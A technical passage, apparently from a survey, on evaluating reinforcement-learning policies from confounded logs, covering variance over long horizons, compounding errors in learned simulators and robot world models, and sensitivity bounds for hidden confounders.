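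Deleting confounders did much less damage in their other experiment, which used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight treatments and five decisions. They withheld a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype, and the naive and corrected methods learned policies of about equal value. Allowing the policy to use the subtype raised its value by 6.05 points (interval 5.58 to 6.53). Reweighting the logs cannot supply that gain, because it comes from treating patients with different subtypes differently. A variable can therefore be very useful for making decisions even if omitting it from the evaluation does little harm.

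### Why long horizons need the Markov assumption

Even when every confounder is recorded, the log may contain too few relevant episodes. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly between two actions and the evaluation policy is deterministic. At each step, about half of the remaining episodes stop matching the evaluation policy's choices. Of 10,000 episodes, about ten still match after ten steps. After twenty steps, a log of that size has only about a 1% chance of containing even one match.

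A regression helps because the doubly robust estimator then needs the matching episodes only for its corrections. In a small engine-replacement problem with this kind of logging, Rawat found that the estimator's typical error at ten decisions was 0.36, compared with 4.96 for importance sampling. In 21 of the 40 simulated logs, no episode matched the policy at every decision.

Estimates from the logs may also understate the variance. Rawat calculated that the exact variance of the cumulative weight in the home-visiting problem grows by a factor of about 1.43 per decision, which makes it about 80,000 times larger at 64 decisions than at 32. When he instead estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated episodes, the figure for 64 decisions was lower than the figure for 32, because the episodes responsible for nearly all the variance are too rare to turn up. An estimated standard error can therefore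 be far too small at the long horizons where it matters most.

No cleverer estimator can avoid this without further assumptions. Jiang and Li prove, for processes with finitely many observations and actions and a reward only at the end, that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect regression, unless the analyst assumes more about the process. Kallus and Uehara extend this to general processes through the efficiency bound, which is $n$ times the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach as $n$ grows. Without discounting, the bound for a process that may depend on its whole history is

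$$\operatorname{Var}(V_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\rho_{1:t}^2\operatorname{Var}(R_t+V_{t+1}\mid h_t,A_t)\big]$$

This generally grows exponentially with the horizon, as long as the evaluation policy keeps differing from the behaviour policy and the outcomes stay uncertain. Knowing the behaviour probabilities exactly does not lower it.

If the process is Markov, two things change in the formula. The variance depends only on the current state and action, and a marginal weight replaces the cumulative one:

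$$\mu_t(s,a)=\frac{\Pr_{\pi_e}(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)}$$

The marginal weight compares how often the target and logging policies reach a given state and action at step $t$. Earlier actions no longer have to match, because in a Markov process they don't affect the future once the current state is known. With two actions, uniform logging and no states, half of the episodes have the target policy's action at step 10 and get a weight of 2. The cumulative weight would be 1,024 for one episode in 1,024 and zero for the rest.

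If $\mu_t$ never exceeds some constant, the efficiency bound grows at most with the square of the horizon, and the typical error grows at most in proportion to the horizon. The largest possible total reward also grows in proportion to the horizon, so the error need not grow as a share of that total. The constant can be large, however, if the new policy leads patients into states that are rare in the logs. Kallus and Uehara reach this bound with an estimator they call double reinforcement learning, which is the doubly robust estimator with $\mu_t$ in place of $\rho_{1:t}$. Estimators that use marginal weights without a regression are generally less precise.

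If the analyst also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, they can use a single ratio for all steps and pool data across them. According to Rawat, the analyst can then estimate long-run values from long records, even with few people.

| Assumption about the process | Weight | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on the whole history | cumulative, $\rho_{1:t}$ | bound generally grows exponentially |
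| Markov, may change over time | marginal, $\mu_t$ | bound grows at most with $H^2$ if $\mu_t$ is bounded |
| Markov and unchanging | one ratio for all steps | each extra step adds data about the same process |

Rawat's survey includes a study by Liao and colleagues (2021) that relies on the strongest of these assumptions. They used a trial in which a phone app sent activity suggestions with probability 0.6 at each of up to 210 decision times per person. From only 37 people, they estimated that suggesting activity at home or work, compared with never suggesting it, would raise the average logarithm of the step count by 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.40. Cumulative weights would have been unusable here because the chance of receiving a suggestion at 100 decisions in a row is less than one in $10^{22}$.

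The home-visiting simulation shows how much the assumption is worth when it is true. With 64 decisions and 500 episodes, Rawat measured these errors as a share of the true value:

| Estimator | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Model-based, Markov | 0.03 |
| Marginal weights | 0.13 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.21 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.29 |
| Doubly robust | 1.24 |
| Importance sampling, per-step weights | 2.06 |
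| Importance sampling, whole-episode weights | 2.85 |

The ordinary doubly robust estimate's typical error was larger than the value being estimated. At this horizon, the variance was 6.3 for the marginal weight and 5.8 billion for the cumulative weight. But the simulated families followed a Markov process with five recorded states, and the model had exactly the right form, so this ranking is the best case for the model-based estimate.

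A persistent confounder usually makes the Markov assumption false. For "always choose 1", double reinforcement learning with the Markov assumption gives 0.586, with a 95% interval of 0.584 to 0.587 from a million episodes. The history-based interval is 0.963 to 0.976. Both intervals are narrow, but they are far apart and neither contains 0.5. The analyst could try to restore the Markov property by putting the whole history into the state, but Kallus and Uehara point out that the marginal weight then becomes the cumulative weight, so the variance again grows exponentially with the horizon.

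Accepting the higher variance removes the bias only if no unrecorded factor influenced the logged decisions, as in the randomised activity trial. When clinicians acted on a lasting factor that they did not record, the estimate has the same higher variance and is still confounded.

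## When errors in a learned model compound and when they fade

Model-based evaluation had the smallest error in Rawat's home-visiting simulation, where the model had exactly the right form. Real models are usually wrong somewhere. A simulation uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so an error may grow at every step or die out within a few steps. An error in the transition probabilities carries forward in the same way whatever its cause.

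### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first proved in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state the model's mean reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Over $H$ steps, the error in any policy's value is then at most

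$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

With discounting and no fixed end, the limit is $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\epsilon_T/\big(2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$.

A wrong reward adds at most $\epsilon_R$ of error per step, while a wrong transition can affect every later reward, so the total error can grow with the square of the horizon $H$. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this quadratic growth as the reason some algorithms simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. If the only reward comes at the end, wrong transitions can affect only that reward. For that case, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, bound the error from the simulated transitions by $H\epsilon_T/2$, or by 1 if that is smaller.

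The original lemma is loose over long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, and after enough steps that amounts to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the part of the probability on which the model and the true process agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and only the rest can be in the wrong state. Adding up the steps gives

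$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;H-(1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{1-(1-\epsilon_T/2)^H}{\epsilon_T/2}$$

For small errors this is nearly the same as the original bound, but it never exceeds $H$.

In the hospital with hourly shocks, the model has the correct rewards, but its survival probability is 0.02 too high and its failure probability is 0.02 too low, so $\epsilon_T=0.04$.

| Horizon | Original bound | Tight bound | Actual error, permanent failure | Actual error, with recovery |
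|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 99 | 56.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 950 | 2.5 | 28.7 |

Even the tight bound is far above the actual errors, because it has to cover the worst possible process. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the bound. In the true process, everyone stays in the paying state forever, while in the model a fraction $\epsilon_T/2$ leaves at each step and never returns. When the confounder is memoryless, a cap on $\Gamma$ would exclude this pair of process and model, because confounding within the cap can't make an impossible event possible. The worst case under a cap therefore grew only with $H^{3/2}$.

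The $\epsilon_T$ in the lemma is the distance between the model and the truth, but an analyst can only measure the distance between the model and the logs. Luo and colleagues also give a version based on the average error over logged states and actions, with an extra term for how far the evaluation policy departs from the behaviour policy. This version still assumes that the logged transitions follow the true probabilities. An unobserved confounder breaks this assumption, so *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls conventional model learning fundamentally inconsistent there. In the hospital example, $\epsilon_T$ would be 0.04 even with unlimited logs.

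### Why learned simulators drift

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory does not support the reputation of learned models for compounding errors worse than other methods do. Jiang describes the error as linear in the horizon, while Luo and colleagues describe the same bound as quadratic. The descriptions differ because Jiang measures the error relative to the largest possible value, which itself grows with the horizon. On that scale, almost every method that learns from single transitions accumulates error at least linearly, including many that never model the environment. When the goal is to learn a policy, popular model-free methods often accumulate error quadratically.

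Jiang attributes the bad reputation to the training loss. The lemma needs the whole distribution of next states to be nearly right, but many practical models predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the logged one. Suppose a patient's score moves to 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best single prediction under this loss is 5, which may be a score no patient has ever had, and the model then makes its next prediction from that score. Jiang cites experiments in which models trained on screen images produced configurations the real system could never reach, and errors then accumulated badly.

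Squared error is safe if the value function inside the learned model is smooth, meaning that a small change in state changes the value only a little, but not near a threshold, such as the blood pressure at which an organ starts to fail.

Even training on whole simulated runs can favor a wrong model over the true one. One popular loss, associated with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, replays the logged actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the logged ones. Jiang gives a two-decision example. The first decision leads to state A or state C with equal probability, whatever the action. In A, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. A wrong model sends everyone to a state B where both actions earn 1/2. Because the replay ignores which state the logged patient reached, the true model simulates the correct state only half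 the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2 and has an error of 1/4. Training would therefore choose the wrong model, which gives the best policy a value of 1/2 instead of 1.

Low one-step error does not guarantee good long-run behaviour either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned simulator by how often a planner using each one reached its goal. For nearby goals, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as one-step error fell, but for more distant goals, the version with the lowest one-step error did worst. A planner searches for actions that do well in the simulator, so a simulator that fails in planning could still evaluate a fixed policy accurately.

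### A linear example

Suppose the recorded state is a single number $x$, and under the evaluation policy its value an hour later is $x'=ax+b$ on average. Clinicians gave the treatment mostly in hours when an unrecorded factor, drawn independently each hour, was about to raise $x$ anyway. A regression includes this rise in the treatment's estimated effect, so the fitted model has the correct $a$ but has $b+\delta$ in place of $b$.

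Let $e_t$ be the error in the predicted state after $t$ steps. It starts at zero and follows $e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+\delta$, so

$$e_t=\delta\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a}\quad(a\ne1),\qquad e_t=t\,\delta\quad(a=1)$$

The last column shows the error in the value if the reward at each of 20 steps is $x$ itself.

| $a$ | State error, 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Value error, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9δ | 2δ | 2δ | 38δ |
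| 1 | 5δ | 20δ | 50δ | 210δ |
| 1.1 | 6.1δ | 57δ | 1,164δ | 430δ |

At $a=0.5$, each step halves the earlier errors and adds a new $\delta$, so the state error settles at $2\delta$. The value error still grows by about $2\delta$ per step, because every reward is wrong by that much. At $a=1$ the earlier errors don't fade, and at $a=1.1$ each step enlarges them.

The total discounted error over an unlimited horizon is finite only if discounting shrinks errors faster than the dynamics enlarge them, which requires $a\gamma<1$. The total is then $\gamma\delta/\big((1-\gamma)(1-a\gamma)\big)$. At $a=1.1$, it is $900\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.9 but grows without bound for a discount factor of 0.95.

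The same reasoning applies to nonlinear models. If one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $K$, then $K$ replaces $a$ in an upper bound on the error. Luo and colleagues describe methods that constrain $K$ during training for this reason.

Confounding can also bias $a$, for instance if the clinicians' preference for treating in favourable hours was stronger when $x$ was high. Suppose the true value of $a$ is 0.98, the fitted value is 1.01, $b$ is zero, and the patient starts at 1. The real process is then stable but the simulated one is unstable, so after 200 steps the patient is at 0.02 and the simulated patient is at 7.3.

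### What to check, and what the checks can miss

| Condition | Effect on errors | Test in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dynamics | Each step shrinks earlier errors | Run it from two nearby states with the same random draws and see whether the gap closes |
| Instability | Each step enlarges earlier errors | In the same runs, see whether the gap widens |
| Mixing | The process forgets where it was | Start from very different states and count the steps until the distributions of states match |
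| Absorbing states | One wrong transition affects all later rewards | Change the chance of entering them by one percentage point and recompute the value |
| Discounting | Later errors count for less | Recompute with several discount factors, remembering that this changes the quantity estimated |
| Biases of opposite sign | Errors partly cancel | Shift the transitions in one group of states at a time and compare the effects on the value |
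| Feedback from the policy | The policy reacts to wrong states | Compare a policy that reacts to simulated states with a replay of fixed actions |
| Leaving the data | The model has to extrapolate | At each step, count the simulated states and actions with no close match in the logs |

Some of these conditions can either increase or limit the error. An absorbing state gives early errors a large effect, but as the hospital example showed, it also stops the error from growing once nearly everyone has entered it. Feedback can stabilize an unstable process. If the policy at $a=1.1$ lowers $x$ by 0.6 for every unit it observes, the combined process has $a=0.5$ and the error settles at $2\delta$.

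*SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several learned models in simple physical environments. One model was accurate over short periods, but its errors grew exponentially. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

Feedback is most dangerous when an analyst has chosen the policy for its performance in the model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose searching for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its real value, and they prove that this search is a reinforcement learning problem with the model's one-step error as the reward. In their experiments, training against such policies reduced prediction error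 in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Their method compares the simulator with the real environment, so an analyst with only confounded logs would be comparing the simulator with the wrong target.

The tests in the table have a similar limitation because they describe only the fitted dynamics. In the example with $a=0.98$, they would indicate an instability that does not exist. When biases have opposite signs, the tests show how much each group of states matters but not the direction of the clinicians' bias in that group. An analyst has to learn that direction from the clinicians or from an experiment.

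Another common check is to simulate the behaviour policy and compare the results with the logs. Epidemiologists call this simulating the natural course. The check can expose a bad model, but passing it is no evidence against confounding, because when the confounder is memoryless, the MDP learned from confounded logs gives wrong results only under a different policy.

### When a simulator treats its own actions as evidence

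Giving the model a memory of the whole episode can help when the recorded state is inadequate, but it also creates a failure that a one-step model can't have. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from many such episodes that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

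As a prediction about the expert, this is correct. But suppose the model now picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because it treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, its implied belief about the hidden variable $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\;p(a\mid\theta)\;p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

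The middle factor should be left out when the simulation chose the action. This factor carries the same evidence from the clinicians' choices that caused errors in history-based estimators under persistent confounding. In the example with no states, if the simulation chose action 1 ten times in a row, a sequence model would predict a good outcome with probability 0.970, when the true probability is 0.5.

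Observations do not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five arms, of which the best pays off with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Each time the model picks an arm, it treats the choice as evidence and multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given other, is the best by 6. A failure to pay should divide those odds by 3, so even an unrewarded choice doubles them. In two of the three printed runs of twenty rounds, the model settled mostly on a wrong arm. When the researchers left out the evidence from the model's own actions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

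Ortega and colleagues distinguish this self-delusion from ordinary observational confounding. In the boxes example, someone who knows how the hidden variable affects choices and outcomes can remove the middle factor and get the right answer. Someone with only the expert's records can't separate the factors without assumptions about the hidden variable, and they note that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not help. The problem is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden variable, because the actions then add little information about it.

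### The g-null paradox

Long histories cause a different problem when the model consists of ordinary regression equations. Biostatisticians call this form of model-based evaluation the parametric g-formula. Robins and Larry Wasserman showed in 1997 that it can estimate a nonzero effect for a treatment that has none, even with no hidden confounding and an unlimited sample.

Suppose people receive a dose $a_0$, then a yes-or-no health measurement, then a dose $a_1$. The analyst fits a straight-line equation for the final outcome and a logistic equation, which has an S-shaped curve, for the probability of a poor measurement. Simulating the two doses gives a mean outcome of

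$$\theta_0+\theta_2a_1+\theta_3a_0+\theta_1\,\frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_0}}{1+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_0}}$$

If the treatment has no effect on the outcome, the predicted outcome must be the same for every dose. But $\beta_1$ is not zero, because the first dose affects the measurement, and $\theta_1$ is not zero, because the measurement and the outcome both reflect underlying health. The straight line $\theta_3a_0$ would therefore have to cancel an S-shaped curve at every dose. It cannot, so at least one equation must be wrong. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that, as a result, the probability of rejecting the true hypothesis of no effect goes to 1 as a trial grows.

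This did not happen in the HIV trial because the treatment had only two levels. Treatment lowered the chance of a low CD4 count from 0.75 to 0.5, which contributed $32\times0.25=8$ points, and the regression's coefficient of $-8$ cancelled that contribution. With a continuous dose, the two would not cancel exactly.

In *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021) showed that the real issue behind the paradox is ordinary misspecification. For years, users of the method had listed the paradox as a limitation or dismissed it when they had reason to think that the treatment worked, but neither response addresses misspecification. The same contradiction arises if only the later dose has an effect. They also measured the bias in simulated studies of 10,000 people, where the true effect was zero and the average outcome was 500. A hidden health variable affected the measurements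 and the outcome but not the treatment, so there was no hidden confounding. The table gives the bias for a continuous dose.

| How the equations use past measurements | 1 follow-up time | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall average | 18.19 | 48.73 | 50.39 |
| The latest values and an average of the rest | 0.57 | 19.63 | 34.43 |
| Every past value separately | 0.55 | −5.49 | −13.53 |
| Hidden variable included (impossible in practice) | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

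The bias grows with the horizon because there is more history to summarise, and more flexible equations remove most of the bias. With ten follow-up times, though, the 95% intervals from the most flexible version contained the true value only 73% of the time. McGrath and colleagues warn against replacing the equations with machine learning, because a plug-in simulation of this kind can then do worse than one with ordinary equations. They suggest varying the equations and comparing the result with estimates from importance weighting or from backward regressions like those in FQE. These methods rest on different modelling assumptions, so a disagreement would point to misspecification.

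### Policies scored inside world models

Roboticists now use model-based evaluation on a large scale. Their world models are learned simulators, usually video generators that predict the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. A person or another model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. Because the researchers also run the same policies on real robots, these studies can compare estimated values with true ones more directly than most medical studies can.

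Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) also found that pretrained world models underestimated policies, and reports a correlation of 0.87 with real success after further training. Other world models overestimate policies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two, and both made tasks look easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model generated videos of completed tasks after grasps that had failed. An improved model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

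A model can rank policies well even if its predicted success rates are inaccurate. An error that is about the same for every policy leaves the ranking intact, but it would still mislead someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, but the world model was given each policy's recorded actions. Those actions, including any second attempt after a miss, already reflect what the robot saw in the real run. The test measures whether the model predicts the effects of actions, but leaves out the feedback when a policy reacts to a wrong image. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) includes this feedback because each policy acts on the generated frames, so the same policy may take different actions in different world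 models.

Replay can also be inaccurate. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), the correlation across seven policies was 0.61, and the model reproduced only a third of the real successes. The model it replaced reproduced none of them, yet its average error in success rates was 7.6 points. When most attempts fail, a model that nearly always predicts failure can have a low average error. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checked whether seven world models reproduced the reasons for failure. Their estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 points on average, and the best correlation with actual success rates was 0.60.

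There is less evidence about long rollouts. Choromanski and colleagues used eight-second episodes and describe consistent generation for a minute or more as a milestone not yet reached. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) points out that the relevant horizon is the number of times the model generates, since a policy may send many actions at once. For example, an episode of 400 actions sent 50 at a time needs eight generations.

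*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 324,000 generated segments, with about 20 to 30 in each complete episode. Over 40 seconds, general-purpose video models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Ma and colleagues warn that such errors can eventually change the conclusion about a policy. However, they tracked the decline over time through image quality, which does not show how long a ranking of policies remains reliable. Some visual measures were misleading. A steadier background was correlated with worse evaluation overall (−0.45), because a model can keep the background steady by ignoring the robot's actions.

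One way to avoid compounding errors is to predict the outcome directly instead of simulating the steps that lead to it. Lee and colleagues studied software agents that choose which of two machine-learning programs to keep. A model trained directly on the results of real runs picked the better program 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for language models that first predicted how the programs would run. The training labels came from running both programs, so nobody's hidden knowledge had influenced which results were available.

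Robot logs may lack that protection. Suppose a person controlling a robot by hand knows that a bottle is full, which the cameras can't show, and so lifts it with both arms. Two-armed lifts would then look less successful than they are, and the bottle would stay heavy for the whole episode. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives the extreme case. A demonstrator sees a hidden coin and takes action 1 when it shows heads. The demonstrations are identical whether the action or the coin determines success, but always taking action 1 succeeds every time if the action determines it and half the time if the coin does.

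Recordings of a robot's own policy are safer. The policy chooses its actions from images, joint positions and an instruction, so if the world model receives all of these, no unrecorded information can have influenced the actions. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from roughly equal amounts of human control and policy recordings. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's autonomous play and reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates.

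The tendency to wrongly predict success could come from a shortage of recorded failures or from a hidden confounder. Skilled operators usually close the gripper only when it is in position, so a model may learn that closing the gripper lifts the object. The cause is a shortage of failures if the cameras show the gripper's position, and hidden confounding if they don't. Deliberately trying bad actions would help in both cases. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a model on modified actions and raised the share of failures it detected late in an episode from 53% to 70%, at a fixed rate of false alarms. However, the test episodes were also in the training data, and using the model to select actions did not produce a statistically significant gain in real success.

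Comparison with real runs catches confounding along with every other error, but only for the policies and durations tested. An eight-second test of a single lift would reveal little about an error that builds up over many attempts to lift the same heavy bottle.

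## Bounding the value when confounding cannot be ruled out

Running a policy would reveal any error in its estimated value, including error from confounding, but analysts often can't run it. They can then use the logs only to estimate a range for the policy's value, and the width of that range depends on how strong they assume the hidden variable's effect to be.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst sets a cap $\Gamma$ on the strength of confounding and finds the lowest and highest values the policy could have in any process that matches the logs and respects the cap. The analyst then raises $\Gamma$ and repeats. At $\Gamma=1$ the range is a single number, the ordinary estimate. The figure to report is the $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion fails, which statisticians call the design sensitivity. Namkoong and colleagues suggest, for example, the point where the bound on the policy's value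 crosses the value of current practice or a known safety threshold. A cap is necessary because bounds that assume only that rewards are limited are usually too wide to show whether one action is better than another.

### One backup as a linear program

In the hospital with hourly shocks, clinicians treat half of the patients, the logs give a failure rate of 0.08 under treatment, and the true rate is 0.10. Suppose an analyst assumes $\Gamma=2$ on Tan's scale, which happens to be correct. Each logged next-state probability then needs a correcting weight $w$ between 0.75 and 1.5, the limits from the one-step case. Bruns-Smith finds the worst case with a small linear program:

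$$\min_w\;\sum_{s'}w(s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.75\le w(s')\le1.5,\quad\sum_{s'}w(s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=1$$

Minimising the value gives failure, the worse outcome, the largest weight allowed, so its probability becomes $1.5\times0.08=0.12$. Survival gets the remaining 0.88, and its weight of 0.957 is within the limits. Maximising the value gives failure a weight of 0.75 and a probability of 0.06, so the failure rate lies between 0.06 and 0.12. It could reach 0.12 only if every logged failure had happened to a patient with the shock, but a third of them happened to patients without it.

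Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 makes the bound much tighter. Without this requirement, the worst case would give both outcomes a weight of 0.75. Survival would then have probability 0.69 and failure 0.06, leaving a quarter of the patients unaccounted for. Bruns-Smith also derives a naive bound without the requirement and finds it too conservative to use, especially over long horizons.

For several decisions, the analyst solves the program at the last one, puts the result into the program for the decision before, and continues back to the start. When failure is permanent and the policy treats everyone, $\Gamma=2$ gives these ranges:

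| Horizon | Lowest value | True value | Logged value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.94 | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 6.01 | 6.51 | 7.07 | 7.69 |
| 20 | 7.69 | 8.78 | 10.14 | 11.83 |
| 100 | 8.33 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 16.63 |

At ten hours, leaving out the sum-to-1 requirement would lower the bottom of the range from 6.01 to 3.15.

Now suppose that patients fail at a rate of 0.112 per hour under current practice, which can be measured directly from the logs. Treating everyone correctly appears better. Its worst-case failure rate is $0.08\times(0.5+0.5\,\Gamma)$, which reaches 0.112 at $\Gamma=1.8$, so the design sensitivity is 1.8. This threshold is the same at every horizon, even though the range of possible values widens, because both policies' values depend on the hourly failure rate in the same way. But the real $\Gamma$ is 2, so an analyst who assumed the correct cap could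 not confirm that treating everyone is better, even though it is true, because the bound allows for the worst hidden variable of a given strength and the actual one is usually less harmful.

### When working backwards is valid

In a robust Markov decision process, an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Solving it backwards, one state and action at a time, requires rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others.

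With a memoryless confounder, the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, but not quite separately for each action within a state. For each value of the confounder, the clinicians' action probabilities must sum to 1, so a value that makes them less likely to choose one treatment must make them more likely to choose another. Bruns-Smith and Zhou explain that with two actions the separate worst cases can all occur together, so the bound is sharp, meaning that no narrower range is justified under the same assumptions. With three or more actions, these worst cases may contradict each other, so the bound is still valid but may be wider than necessary. Bruns-Smith's model-based method treats all the actions in a state jointly and can still work backwards through the decisions.

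A persistent confounder links decisions at different states and times because the same hidden value influenced all of them. Kallus and Zhou point out that when the permitted set does not split by state, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

The backward calculation also lets the worst-case transitions change from one hour to the next, even if the analyst believes the real ones are constant. Kausik and colleagues instead search for a single set of transition probabilities that applies at every step. They prove the resulting lower bound is never looser than the one from the backward calculation. On a four-by-four grid with eight decisions and $\Gamma$ from 1 to 50, it was at least as tight from all 16 starting squares and clearly tighter from some. However, the search is a nonconvex optimisation, which is harder to solve. They offer a faster version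 based on gradient descent, but it may stop before it reaches the true minimum, and the reported "lower bound" would then be too high.

### One confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues avoid the problem of linked decisions by assuming that the hidden variable influenced only one decision, at a known time. In their sepsis example, unrecorded illnesses affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but clinicians then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The hidden variable may persist and affect every later state and reward, so the confounder does not have to be memoryless.

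The paper derives two lower bounds on the policy's value, both of which cap the odds on Rosenbaum's scale at $\Gamma$. The naive bound divides positive importance-weighted outcomes by $\Gamma$ and multiplies negative ones by it. The sharper bound uses the fact that patients who received an action need no correction for that decision. Only the outcomes that the other patients would have had under that action are unknown. The method estimates the lowest average those outcomes could have by fitting a regression in which squared errors count $\Gamma$ times as much when the logged outcome is below the prediction.

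For a single treatment decision in the shock example, $\Gamma$ is 4 on Rosenbaum's scale. Survival among the treated is 0.92, and the lopsided regression gives

$$\frac{0.92}{0.92+4\times0.08}=0.742$$

as the lowest possible survival rate among the untreated, had they been treated. Averaging the two halves gives 0.831, a failure rate of 0.169. The cap of 2 on Tan's scale gave 0.12 for the same logs and the same hidden variable. Rosenbaum's cap also admits stronger confounders than the real one, so two correct analyses can report quite different ranges.

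When more decisions follow the confounded one, the regression must predict outcomes multiplied by the later importance weights. This requires only one regression per possible action, whereas bounding each later sequence of actions separately would require one per sequence. But the worst case can also reflect chance variation in those weights, so the bound may be loose. The bound is exact when the confounded decision comes last.

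The researchers tested the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions. They compared the two rules that differ only in whether they give antibiotics on arrival. Giving antibiotics was truly better, but the confounding exaggerated the benefit. Their second simulator models children with autism who speak very little and receive either therapist-led language training or a speech-generating device. The clinician's choice at week 12 may be confounded. Here the researchers compared two policies, one that starts with training and adds the device for slow responders and one that uses the device throughout. The table shows the largest $\Gamma$ at which each method could still confirm the better policy.

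| Simulator | Actual $\Gamma$ | Sharper bound | Naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism | 1 (no confounding) | 2.78 | 1.32 |

An analyst using the naive bound would have abandoned a correct ranking at a third of the confounding that the ranking could withstand. In a version of the autism simulator where the policy that adapts to the child's progress was worse, the ordinary estimate ranked that policy first. The sharper bound at the correct $\Gamma$ of 2 showed that confounding alone could explain the policy's apparent advantage.

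A threshold of 5.6 applies only to confounding of the first decision. The ranking may still fail at a lower threshold if several decisions are confounded. If it fails with one confounded decision, it would also fail when several may be confounded, since that includes the case where only one is. Namkoong and colleagues consider extending the method to between two and five confounded decisions, but the optimisation would then involve products of unknown ratios and would no longer be convex. Their method also relies on importance weights, and they found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions.

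### Limiting the effect on outcomes as well

A cap on $\Gamma$ does not limit the hidden variable's effect on the next state. Clinicians may know enough to rule out extreme effects, so Bruns-Smith adds a second cap, $\Delta$, on how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of each next state from the logged odds.

In the hospital example, the shock raises the odds of failure under treatment to 2.19 times the odds in the logged data. With $\Gamma=2$, $\Delta=2.19$ and an even chance of a shock, the possible failure rates run from 0.070 to 0.10, and the upper end equals the true rate. With $\Gamma$ alone, the range was 0.06 to 0.12.

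Bruns-Smith tried both methods on four small simulated tasks, in which the evaluation policy was better than the behaviour policy and a memoryless confounder could affect every decision. With $\Gamma$ alone, the backward calculation guaranteed the improvement up to about $\Gamma=6$ in one task, but lost the guarantee before $\Gamma$ reached 3 in the others. In a grid task, adding $\Delta=2$ preserved the guarantee for every $\Gamma$ tested, up to 10. In a version of the Mountain Car control problem, treating the actions jointly preserved it even with almost no limit on $\Delta$.

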